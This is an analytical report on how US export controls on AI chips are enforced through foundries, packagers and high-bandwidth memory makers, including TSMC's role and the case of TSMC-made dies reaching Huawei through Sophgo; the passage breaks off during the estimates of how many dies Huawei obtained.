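# Foundries, Advanced Packaging and High-Bandwidth Memory Suppliers as Enforcement Points for AI Chip Rules

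## How an AI chip is made and why a few suppliers can bind many designers

AI chips are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Data centres run them by the thousand to train AI models and answer users' requests. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design these chips, but none of the four owns a factory that could make one. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The largest by far is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Other suppliers make the memory that sits beside the processor, and some specialise in packaging the parts into one working unit.

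Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Export rules usually bind whoever sells the finished product, but they can also bind the companies that make it. A rule on the makers reaches every designer who needs them, including designers unknown to US regulators. How well that works depends on who has the chip at each stage of manufacture, what they can tell about it, and whether the designer could take the order elsewhere.

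### From design to server

This section uses Nvidia's H200, a data centre processor that went on sale in 2024, as its example. Newer processors are made in the same steps, often with more pieces of silicon in the package.

Nvidia's engineers first describe what the circuits should do, and specialised software turns that description into a layout, the geometry of every layer of the chip. The layout has to follow the manufacturing rules of one process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres). The H200 uses a version of TSMC's 5 nm family. The foundry shares these rules only under a confidentiality agreement. Moving a finished layout to another company's node means redoing much of the physical design, which takes many months and costs a great deal. Before any chip exists, the software vendor could already refuse a licence and the foundry could refuse to share its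 rules.

The designer then hands the finished design to the foundry as a very large file of shapes, a step called tape-out. The foundry uses the file to make masks, the patterned plates that project each layer onto silicon. Refusing an order costs a foundry least at tape-out, because it has not yet committed any wafers (the discs of silicon on which it builds chips).

US rules call the foundry a "front-end fabricator". The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists its main processes as photolithography, which prints a pattern with light; etch, which cuts material away; and deposition, which adds new material. The foundry repeats these steps for every layer, which takes around three months for an advanced chip. An H200's main die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, so a standard wafer has room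 for only about sixty. The foundry holds the wafers throughout and can stop work or decline to ship.

An AI company can't use a bare processor die without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The H200 has six such stacks. A memory manufacturer makes them and could refuse to supply them. TSMC then joins the processor die and the memory using CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), a packaging technology that places them side by side on a layer of very fine wiring. TSMC is therefore both the foundry and the packager for the H200. A designer may instead have the wafers sent to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT). The foundry then hands over the dies before the product is built, and it may never learn how many of them go into one package.

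In final testing, the test company runs each packaged chip, discards the failures and sorts the rest by how much of the chip works. This is the first point in the chain where someone other than the designer could measure the product's speed, although the tester normally runs a programme that the designer wrote. Server manufacturers then mount the chips on boards, typically eight H200s to a machine, and sell the machines to cloud companies and other buyers.

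After this point, the number of companies handling the chips grows quickly. Distributors, resellers, freight companies and data centre operators may all take possession of a server. Any of them could refuse a suspicious customer, but a smuggler needs only one that won't. Earlier in the process, between tape-out and final test, two or three companies handle all the chips.

### How US rules measure a chip

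A supplier that must refuse certain chips needs to know how those chips are defined. US rules put the most powerful AI chips in a category labeled 3A090.a, which is defined by two numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full formulas for both.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures computing speed:

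TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because industry datasheets count one multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's TPP. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts, and if it contains several processing units, their results are added together. The formula doesn't count the faster mode that many chips have for skipping zeros in the data.

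Performance density relates that speed to the amount of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies, not memory stacks, and only those made on nodes with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. In practice, these are nodes of roughly 16 nm and newer.

A data-centre chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more. These thresholds are still in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's November 2026 changes, which do not include the thresholds.

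Nvidia's published figures put the H200 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, without the zero-skipping mode. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the rate doubles and the result is the same. Dividing by 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4. The H200 exceeds both thresholds more than three times over. (In January 2026 BIS drew a further line at a TPP of 21,000, below which it would consider licences for China case by case under certain conditions, and the rule in the Federal Register names the H200 as an example of a chip below it.)

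The density test is there because buyers could get around a limit on speed alone by wiring together several smaller chips. A data centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 avoids 3A090.a only if it uses more than about 811 square millimetres of silicon, which makes it an expensive way to buy computing power. At the bottom of the range, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is covered if it uses 270 square millimetres or less.

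The foundry can measure only one of these inputs itself, the die area. The peak rate comes from the designer, and under the rule it is the highest figure that the manufacturer claims in its own literature. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip that the company designed for China, shows that this figure can determine whether a chip falls under 3A090.a. By most accounts the H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H200 with much of the processing switched off, so the two would look alike on the wafer. But the H20's published speed gives a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, well outside 3A090.a.

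Whether a chip is exempt also depends on its purpose. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 is exempt if its designer neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, and nobody can tell how a chip was marketed by inspecting it.

### The theory of gatekeepers

Lawyers have long thought about this kind of arrangement, mostly with accountants and banks in mind. In the standard treatment, *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit an offence nor profit much from it but could have stopped it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Gatekeeper liability is the form of this liability that applies to private parties who can block misconduct by refusing to take part. An auditor, for example, can stop a company from selling its shares by refusing to sign its accounts.

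Kraakman thought this made sense only when four conditions hold. Ordinary penalties on the wrongdoer must fail to deter serious misconduct. The gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason of its own to prevent it. The gatekeeper must also be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers. Finally, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

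AI chips meet the opening condition fairly clearly, at least for some designers. A fine does little to deter a shell company with no assets, or a firm in a country that won't enforce US judgments, but either one still needs someone to manufacture its chip. A foundry acting as gatekeeper earns money from every order it accepts and bears none of the harm if the chips end up in a military laboratory, so without a legal duty it has only its reputation to worry about.

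The remaining two conditions are where suppliers differ from one another, and they bundle together several things that are easier to judge apart. Four tests do the job:

- Coverage: how much of the world's production of controlled chips passes through suppliers that the rule binds.
- Visibility: whether the supplier can tell a controlled chip from a permitted one, using facts that it can check without trusting the customer.
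- Ability to refuse: whether the supplier can legally, contractually and commercially decline the order, early enough to matter.
- Lack of substitutes: whether a designer who meets a refusal has anywhere else to go that the rule does not reach.

A supplier may be free to refuse an order but unable to stop the chip from being made. If a company that makes lids for chip packages refused an order, for example, the buyer could get lids from another company.

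The practical case for using chip suppliers follows from these tests. A regulator has few firms to supervise, and those firms already keep detailed records of what they make and for whom. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2025 rule for foundries and packagers to bring in only about 375 more licence applications a year. Enforcement also depends less on designers' willingness to comply, because a foundry can stop a chip by refusing to make it. The designer would find that production nearly impossible to replace. A company that loses access to a 3 nm production line can't build its own, since a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to construct, and requires process knowledge that only a few firms have.

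A foundry's early involvement also helps with enforcement. Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers who act as bouncers, turning people away, from those who act as chaperones, whose continuing relationship lets them notice trouble. A foundry can do both because it chooses its customers and then works with each one for months before the first wafer ships.

### Who makes the leading-edge chips

TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TSMC's revenue for the quarter was about 40.2 billion dollars, compared with 3.26 billion for Samsung, according to 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高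 市占72.5%稱王*. Counterpoint Research separately estimates TSMC's share at 73 percent.

Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC's share to reach a much lower 44 percent this year. IDC counts a wider industry, including companies that manufacture their own designs, so the two figures don't conflict.

These shares cover chips of every kind, including cheap controllers for household appliances, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Industry estimates commonly put its share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90%. Zeng names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the AI customers driving demand for advanced nodes, and Lapedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground* includes all three among TSMC's customers. Broadcom's business includes chips for other companies, such as Google, whose plans it turns into manufacturable designs. TSMC also makes Amazon's Trainium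 and Microsoft's Maia processors, as well as Intel's Gaudi 3 AI processor, even though Intel has leading-edge factories of its own.

Samsung and Intel are real competitors, though. Both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were Samsung's Exynos 2600, a phone processor, and Intel's Panther Lake, a personal computer processor, rather than data centre AI chips. Samsung does have outside AI customers. The start-up Groq chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023, and Tesla signed a 16.5 billion dollar contract in 2025 for its AI6 chip. Counterpoint Research notes that Samsung is still working to raise the yield (the share of dies that work) of its 2 nm process. Intel has a smaller outside business, but Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would have a chip made on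 Intel's 18A process, which is also used for Panther Lake.

This competition weakens the case for enforcement less than it might seem. A designer that TSMC turns away can go to Samsung instead only if Samsung works under different rules. If one rule binds all three companies, their combined share matters much more than how they divide it. The substitutes that matter are factories outside the rule's reach, which at the leading edge means Chinese ones.

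The present shortage also means a foundry loses less money by refusing a customer. AI processors are keeping TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full, as 蘇 reports, and TSMC has raised its target for 3 nm to 165,000 wafers a month and its wafer prices by more than 5 percent, according to Zeng. Packaging capacity is tight too. A foundry can therefore drop a doubtful customer and fill the slot the same week. In a slump, when idle machines cost money every day, the same decision would hurt, so a regulator should probably not assume that foundries will always be as willing to refuse customers as they are in 2026.

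### Why not go to the designers?

One objection to regulating through suppliers is that large AI chips also have few designers. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and a handful of cloud companies account for most of the world's output outside China, so a regulator could deal with them directly. Unlike the foundry, a designer knows the chip's real speed, which parts are switched off, what the chip is for and, in many cases, who is buying it. The designer is also the only one who can easily change what a chip contains.

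In explaining its foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) acknowledged that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from that file even when the foundry is allowed to analyse it. The Bureau therefore preferred facts that suppliers can check. The foundry knows the process node immediately, and the foundry and the packager can together establish the number of transistors. But one way to clear a chip under the rule is for a designer trusted by the US government to state its performance, so supplier enforcement still relies on designers for the number that defines the controlled category.

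The case for regulating designers directly is strong for Nvidia but weak for a newly registered company. Nvidia has a great deal to lose, so ordinary penalties work on it and, by Kraakman's own conditions, a gatekeeper adds little. But the Bureau of Industry and Security described persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and warned that a designer might misstate what its chip can do. Anyone with money, engineers and design software can become a chip designer, under as many names as they like. New designers can therefore appear far more easily than new leading-edge foundries. So the two approaches mostly cover different companies, with direct rules for the large, known designers and foundry enforcement for anyone else who might place an order.

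Suppliers have a weakness that a single designer lacks, because each knows only part of the product. The foundry sees a die, the packager sees how many dies go into the product and whether memory goes in with them, and the memory maker sees an order for stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a customer who orders a die just small enough to avoid suspicion, then has an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) build it into a package that exceeds the limit. In that case, each supplier could truthfully report that nothing looked wrong.

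*The New Gatekeepers*, a legal study of firms that must police other firms, finds that this arrangement gives regulators who are short of resources a promising tool, but warns that a badly designed version creates a large area of unaccountable power. A chip foundry, for example, risks a US penalty if it wrongly accepts an order, but if it wrongly refuses one, it loses only a small customer it can replace from the queue. It will therefore err towards refusing a legitimate start-up with an unusual design and no track record. If the foundry is TSMC, the start-up may have no other practical way to get its chip made.

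## How US export law reaches factories in Taiwan and South Korea

A chip that TSMC makes in Tainan for a Taiwanese customer may never enter the United States, and the sale may not involve any American company. US rules can still apply to the chip because of the machines used to make it. American companies build much of the equipment in chip factories, including etch and deposition machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research and inspection machines from KLA. Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad with such machines can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export controls. The rule has several versions, and the ones relevant here cover either a type of chip or a named customer.

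### From a US machine to a licence requirement

Suppose a company in Taipei designs an AI chip as fast as the H200 and TSMC manufactures it. The foreign-direct product rule that covers such chips is § 734.9(h), the advanced computing rule. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two ways a chip can be connected closely enough to US technology, neither of which requires the chip to contain American parts. The chip may be the direct product of certain US technology or software, meaning that someone used the technology or software to produce it. Or it may come from a factory where a "major component" is a direct product of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so a single American etch machine on the line can be enough.

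A foundry would have trouble arguing that it uses no US machines. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS concluded, partly from supply chain data, that US tools are so common in chip factories that companies should presume at least one was used to make any given chip. BIS wrote this presumption for a different version of the rule, which covers chipmaking equipment bound for Chinese factories, but the definition of a major component is the same. BIS also counts packaging and testing as part of a chip's production, so a foundry that removed every US machine would still need a packager and a tester without US machines to fall outside the rule.

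Whether the rule applies also depends on the type of chip. § 734.9(h) covers chips in the 3A090 categories, along with computers and other products that contain them. It normally doesn't cover a phone processor from the same production line. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls under category 3A090.c, so the rule also covers the stacks that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), by the law firm Cleary, gives the threshold as a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which BIS believes every HBM stack then in production exceeded.

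Until January 2025, the rule also required that the seller know, or have reason to know, that the chip was going to certain countries or to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to license AI chips worldwide, country by country, changed the destination to "any location worldwide" (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. But it kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h), which Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

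Foundries often send their dies to a packager in the same country. Under the old wording, a foundry could argue that these dies were outside US jurisdiction because it knew of no onward sale to a restricted buyer. It can no longer make that argument, because a 3A090 chip made with a US tool is now subject to US rules wherever it is going.

The Taipei company does not need a licence for every sale that is subject to the rules. It can sell its chip to an ordinary Taiwanese data centre without one, but it needs one to ship to China, to much of the Middle East and Central Asia, and, since November 2026, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts shipments to US-headquartered companies in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

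The buyer's identity can also trigger the requirement. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan orders the chip, the seller needs a licence even though Japan is a close US ally. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), a client note, describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed this. The seller also needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, about 760 H200s. BIS may grant any of these licences, including some for China under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

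These requirements could have held up ordinary manufacturing, because companies in Malaysia and Singapore package and test many of the world's chips. BIS therefore kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. The original version, from January 2025, let private companies receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store them, as long as the final customers were outside China and the other embargoed countries. In return, exporters had to count the chips entering and leaving each facility and update those records at least every six months.

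The rule also covers designs. If a company headquartered in China uses US design software to develop the technology for producing a mask, wafer or die for a 3A090 chip, that technology is subject to US rules. US law can therefore apply as early as tape-out.

### The rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, yet TSMC went on making its chips for more than a year. Companies need a licence to send goods to a foreign party on the list, but only if the goods are already subject to US export rules. TSMC judged that its wafers contained too little American content by value to be covered. BIS closed this gap in May 2020 with a foreign direct product rule written for Huawei, and broadened the rule that August. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September. By most estimates, Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer, with about 14% of revenue in 2019.

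That version is now § 734.9(e)(1). Lawyers call it the footnote 1 rule because footnote 1 in the Entity List marks the companies it covers. The rule was in that footnote until BIS gathered the different versions in one place in 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). It has no speed threshold and covers any product of the listed US technology, including an unfinished wafer, if the seller knows or has reason to know that a footnote 1 company is buying it, ordering it or putting it into a product.

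The two versions therefore cover different orders. TSMC needs a US licence to make even a simple Wi-Fi chip for Huawei. It can make the same chip without one for a Chinese start-up that isn't on the list, but § 734.9(h) applies if the start-up orders an AI processor as fast as the H200.

BIS later used the Huawei model against other targets. In 2022 it added footnote 4 for Chinese organisations it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to the training guide *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In December 2024 it added footnote 5, which covers manufacturing equipment for listed chipmakers.

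A listed company can get around controls on named companies by ordering through one that isn't listed, which is how Huawei obtained the TSMC-made dies in its Ascend processors. In September 2025 BIS tried to narrow this gap by automatically extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended that rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Even in force, an ownership test wouldn't catch a front company with no formal tie to Huawei. § 734.9(h) is harder to evade this way because a front company in China needs a licence for a 3A090 chip whoever is behind it, though a front company in Taiwan may not need one.

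### What the suppliers' own governments require

From 2020 to 2025, US law was the main barrier to TSMC supplying Huawei. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted parties only in June 2025, among 601 entities from several countries. Taiwanese companies now need their government's approval to sell either company any goods on Taiwan's control list.

Taiwan's penalties for many breaches have been light. A summary of Taiwanese law on the industry site SemiWiki lists administrative fines of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (roughly US$2,000 to US$100,000), along with suspension of trading rights for up to a year or loss of registration. One server with eight H200s costs more than the largest fine. *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (Taipei Times, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Taiwan did not consider unauthorised exports of AI chips to China a crime, although US rules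 already banned them.

The government plans to change this. In October 2026 the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed to Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, and that sending restricted AI hardware to China would then be a criminal offence under the Foreign Trade Act. 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026) reports his statement, which gave no starting date. Offenders could face five-year prison terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The existing restrictions cover blacklisted companies such as Huawei, but people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the new ones might cover all customers in China. The trade ministry usually revises its control lists once a year, after a 60-day preview period, according to Taipei Times (2025), so the change could take some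 months.

The new offence would add little for TSMC, which already has to refuse these orders under US law. It would matter more for the resellers and server companies further along the supply chain. BIS can fine a Taiwanese reseller or cut it off from US goods, but it can't search a warehouse in Taoyuan or arrest anyone there, as Taiwanese prosecutors can once the export itself is a crime.

South Korea's main export law is also called the Foreign Trade Act in English. Companies need a licence to export "strategic items", and unlicensed exports can bring up to seven years in prison. The list of items mostly follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. Wassenaar has no category for HBM, and South Korea doesn't appear to have created its own. A separate law on industrial technology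 restricts the transfer of advanced memory know-how to stop rivals from copying Samsung and SK Hynix, but it does not prevent the two companies from selling finished memory. The US rule therefore seems to be the main restriction on HBM exports, as it was with TSMC and Huawei before 2025.

South Korean governments have cooperated with US controls while bargaining over how much they burden Korean companies. When BIS restricted HBM in December 2024, the South Korean government said that it expected a limited effect on its companies and would keep consulting the US government. It has worried more about the memory factories that Samsung and SK Hynix own in China, which need a steady supply of US equipment. The two companies had open-ended US permission to bring in this equipment until the end of 2025, when BIS replaced it with annual approvals. Needing a new approval every year gives them a strong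 reason to follow the HBM rules carefully.

### If a government objects

BIS did not need Taiwan's consent to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, and a Taiwanese objection alone would not have changed TSMC's obligations under US law. A government could go further than objecting and pass a blocking statute, which forbids companies to obey another country's sanctions. The European Union has had one since 1996. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated the statute to protect European companies doing business there, but most of the large ones left anyway because the American market was worth more to them.

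TSMC would face an even more lopsided choice, because customers based in North America provide about three quarters of its revenue and its factories depend on American suppliers for parts and repairs. But cutting TSMC off from US equipment would also stop production for Nvidia and Apple, so fines are a more credible threat. Threatening a cutoff works much better against a small packager or reseller that American companies could do without.

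In practice the United States prefers to work with allied governments. BIS's December 2024 equipment rules largely exempt exporters in listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS explained that these governments belong to international export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the key equipment themselves. Taiwan and South Korea were not on the list, though one of the rules also exempts exporters in countries that adopt equivalent controls. In the November 2026 rule, BIS more bluntly threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

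Taiwan's planned offence also stems partly from trade negotiations with the United States. 自由時報 reports Kung as saying that future measures on some controlled items would correspond to American ones because Taiwan had made many commitments in this year's trade agreement with the United States. Commitments made in a tariff deal could weaken if the deal collapses. But Taiwan also has its own security reasons to restrict chip sales, and it has begun to use such restrictions as a diplomatic tool. In September 2025 it announced its first unilateral chip export controls on a country, South Africa, which had been downgrading ties with Taipei. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Weaponizes Chip Sector to Deter China on World Stage* (2025) describes the move as part of a wider strategy.

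### If factories replace their US tools

The legal basis for these controls would disappear if TSMC could make chips without American technology. The European satellite maker Thales Alenia Space tried something similar in the 2000s. It sold satellites that it advertised as free of parts controlled under US arms export rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The company dropped the line around 2013, after US officials concluded that some of the parts were controlled.

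A foundry would find it harder than a satellite maker to remove US technology, because it would have to replace its machines as well as change its product. Japan's Tokyo Electron could supply substitutes for some American etch and deposition equipment, but the American company KLA has more than half of the market for inspection machines. TSMC's most advanced nodes also depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML builds their light sources in San Diego. Each replacement machine would need months of adjustment to match the old yield, at a time when TSMC's advanced lines are full.

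China offers the best test of whether chipmakers can do without US technology, since its companies have the most reason to try. In December 2024, BIS found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign chipmaking equipment that was made with US technology or needed chips made with US tools to work. BIS has an interest in this conclusion and did not publish the supply chain data behind it, but the finding is consistent with what the Chinese government has asked of its chipmakers. Late in 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring them to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The requirement is a large change from a few years earlier, but it also suggests that officials did not think chipmakers could replace all foreign equipment yet.

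So a foundry outside China probably can't escape the rule this way within the next several years, and TSMC has little reason to try because it has American customers. The longer-term danger is that Chinese toolmakers become good enough to equip a competitive foundry that the rule wouldn't cover.

### If China retaliates

China has so far responded to the Taiwanese plan only verbally. In June 2026 Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, accused the Taiwanese authorities of reckless economic decoupling and said the controls would damage Taiwan's own chip industry, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). Chen also invited Taiwanese businesses to invest on the mainland.

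China has taken action against other companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, a US company and one of the three large makers of HBM. In October 2025 it sanctioned five US subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of assisting a US investigation into Chinese shipping. It suspended the sanctions a month later. The Hanwha case is the closer parallel because China punished a company from a US ally for cooperating with Washington.

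Samsung and SK Hynix are more exposed to pressure from China than TSMC is. Both make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in China, where local officials could delay permits or order inspections without announcing sanctions. TSMC has factories in Nanjing and Shanghai, but they make older kinds of chip and matter less to its business. China also needs TSMC, which makes advanced phone processors for Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List. A ban on dealing with TSMC would hurt those companies first.

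China can also put pressure on the United States directly, and this has already worked. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals needed for chip equipment and many other products. It also claimed authority over some foreign goods that contain them, much as the US rule does with American technology. In the truce that followed, China suspended those controls and the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies. Neither TSMC nor the Taiwanese government took part in that decision. US enforcement through foundries therefore seems more likely to weaken because the United States makes a deal with China than because Taiwan or South Korea refuses to cooperate.

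## How TSMC-made dies reached Huawei's Ascend processors

In October 2024, four years after US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, news outlets reported that a Canadian research firm had opened an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched a design that TSMC was manufacturing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company that was not on the Entity List at the time. Published estimates of the number of such dies fall between 2 and 3 million, enough for roughly a million of Huawei's best processors. This is the largest known failure of US controls at a foundry, and BIS rewrote its rules for foundries less than three months after the reports.

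### From the 2020 cutoff to Sophgo's orders

TSMC made the main die of the original Ascend 910 on a 7 nm-class process from 2019 until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* describes how Huawei was preparing in 2020 to sell AI processors to Chinese government agencies, which the Communist Party had ordered to drop foreign technology within three years. The US rule stopped TSMC from making the processors, and Nvidia benefited.

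Huawei could then turn to SMIC, whose 7 nm line was new and unreliable, or find another company to place orders with TSMC, and it seems to have done both.

Sophgo was a believable customer. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* reports that Bitmain, a Chinese company best known for Bitcoin mining machines, spun Sophgo off in 2020 and that the two companies share a co-founder, Micree Zhan. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. Nobody has published the orders, and their dates are uncertain. Tom's Hardware places production in 2023 and 2024, while the research institute Epoch AI dates the purchases to 2024.

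### The teardown and the US response

The research firm was TechInsights, which takes electronics apart and sells its findings to subscribers. It told TSMC about the die before publishing, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department in early October 2024, according to a source cited by The Japan Times (2024). Bloomberg reported the finding on 22 October in *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, carried by Bloomberg Law (2024).

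Some early reports gave TSMC more credit. DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reports that TSMC alerted the government after receiving a suspicious order for a chip resembling the Huawei processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* mentions an account in which TSMC uncovered the scheme and refused the order. TSMC may well have spotted and refused a later order, but by then it had shipped a very large number of dies.

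TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, which does not rule out sales to Sophgo. Huawei told Bloomberg that the Ascend 910B did not exist, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo the same month, after finding that Sophgo's chip matched the one in the 910B, according to a Reuters report cited in Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* Sophgo said in a statement on its website that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, that it complied with US export controls, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report showing this, but it has not published the report.

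In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or below to China if they could be used for AI, according to a Reuters article reprinted in Claims Journal as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule, so it could act within weeks. The restriction was based on process node instead of chip speed, so enforcing it depended less on what designers told TSMC.

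On 15 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sophgo and 15 other organisations to the Entity List and issued the foundry due diligence rule, which presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted until a trusted party attests otherwise. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS accused the listed companies of helping Beijing develop its own advanced chip production but did not mention Huawei. The US government has not publicly charged Sophgo with diverting the dies.

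### What a teardown can and cannot establish

To identify a die, analysts remove the package, photograph the silicon and cut through it to measure its structures under an electron microscope. The spacing of the transistors and wires, the materials and the shapes of individual features together identify a foundry's process. Identifying the foundry takes care with Chinese chips, since TechInsights concluded in 2022 that SMIC's 7 nm process was a close copy of TSMC's. Analysts can also establish with near certainty that two dies come from the same design by comparing their layouts.

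Investigators can't tell from a die who ordered it. TechInsights could show that TSMC had made the die, but only someone with access to TSMC's customer records could connect it to Sophgo. It is also hard to establish when the die was made. A package often carries a date code, but the code records the date of assembly, and the die may have been in storage for a year or more before then. A teardown also can't identify the companies that handled the die between TSMC and Huawei, so investigators need invoices, shipping records and bank transfers to trace them.

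A single processor is also weak evidence about the millions of others. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie, the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both 910Bs and 910Cs (the newer model, which contains two of the dies), and all of them contained TSMC silicon. They don't give the number of samples, and SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so some 910Bs probably contain SMIC dies instead.

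TechInsights found a TSMC die in a 910B, which corrected a mistake that was common until 2025. Before October 2024, most observers assumed that SMIC made the 910B, a reasonable assumption because Huawei had lost access to TSMC and then released a processor with a changed die. Tom's Hardware compared photographs of the old and new dies, found many similarities but fewer cores on the newer one, and attributed it to SMIC. In March 2025, after TechInsights' finding, Tom's Hardware still said that the 910B and 910C had "nothing to do with TSMC", and that TSMC had been tricked into making more of the original 910. It also described the 910C as having one compute die, whereas Epoch AI gives it two, each of about 665 square millimetres.

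Another early theory was that Huawei was using up dies it had bought legally before September 2020. Tom's Hardware raised this possibility in October 2024 but doubted that old stock could supply the more than half a million processors Huawei was thought to be selling that year. The match with Sophgo's design makes the theory even less likely, because TSMC was manufacturing that design years after the cutoff.

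### How many dies Huawei obtained

CSIS gives the lowest estimate. US government officials told the think tank that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. The officials are anonymous, but they may have seen TSMC's figures because the company was cooperating with the Commerce Department.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters did not report how he reached this figure. Patel, Nishball and Xie put the figure at 2.9 million, drawing on SemiAnalysis's commercial model of the data centre industry.

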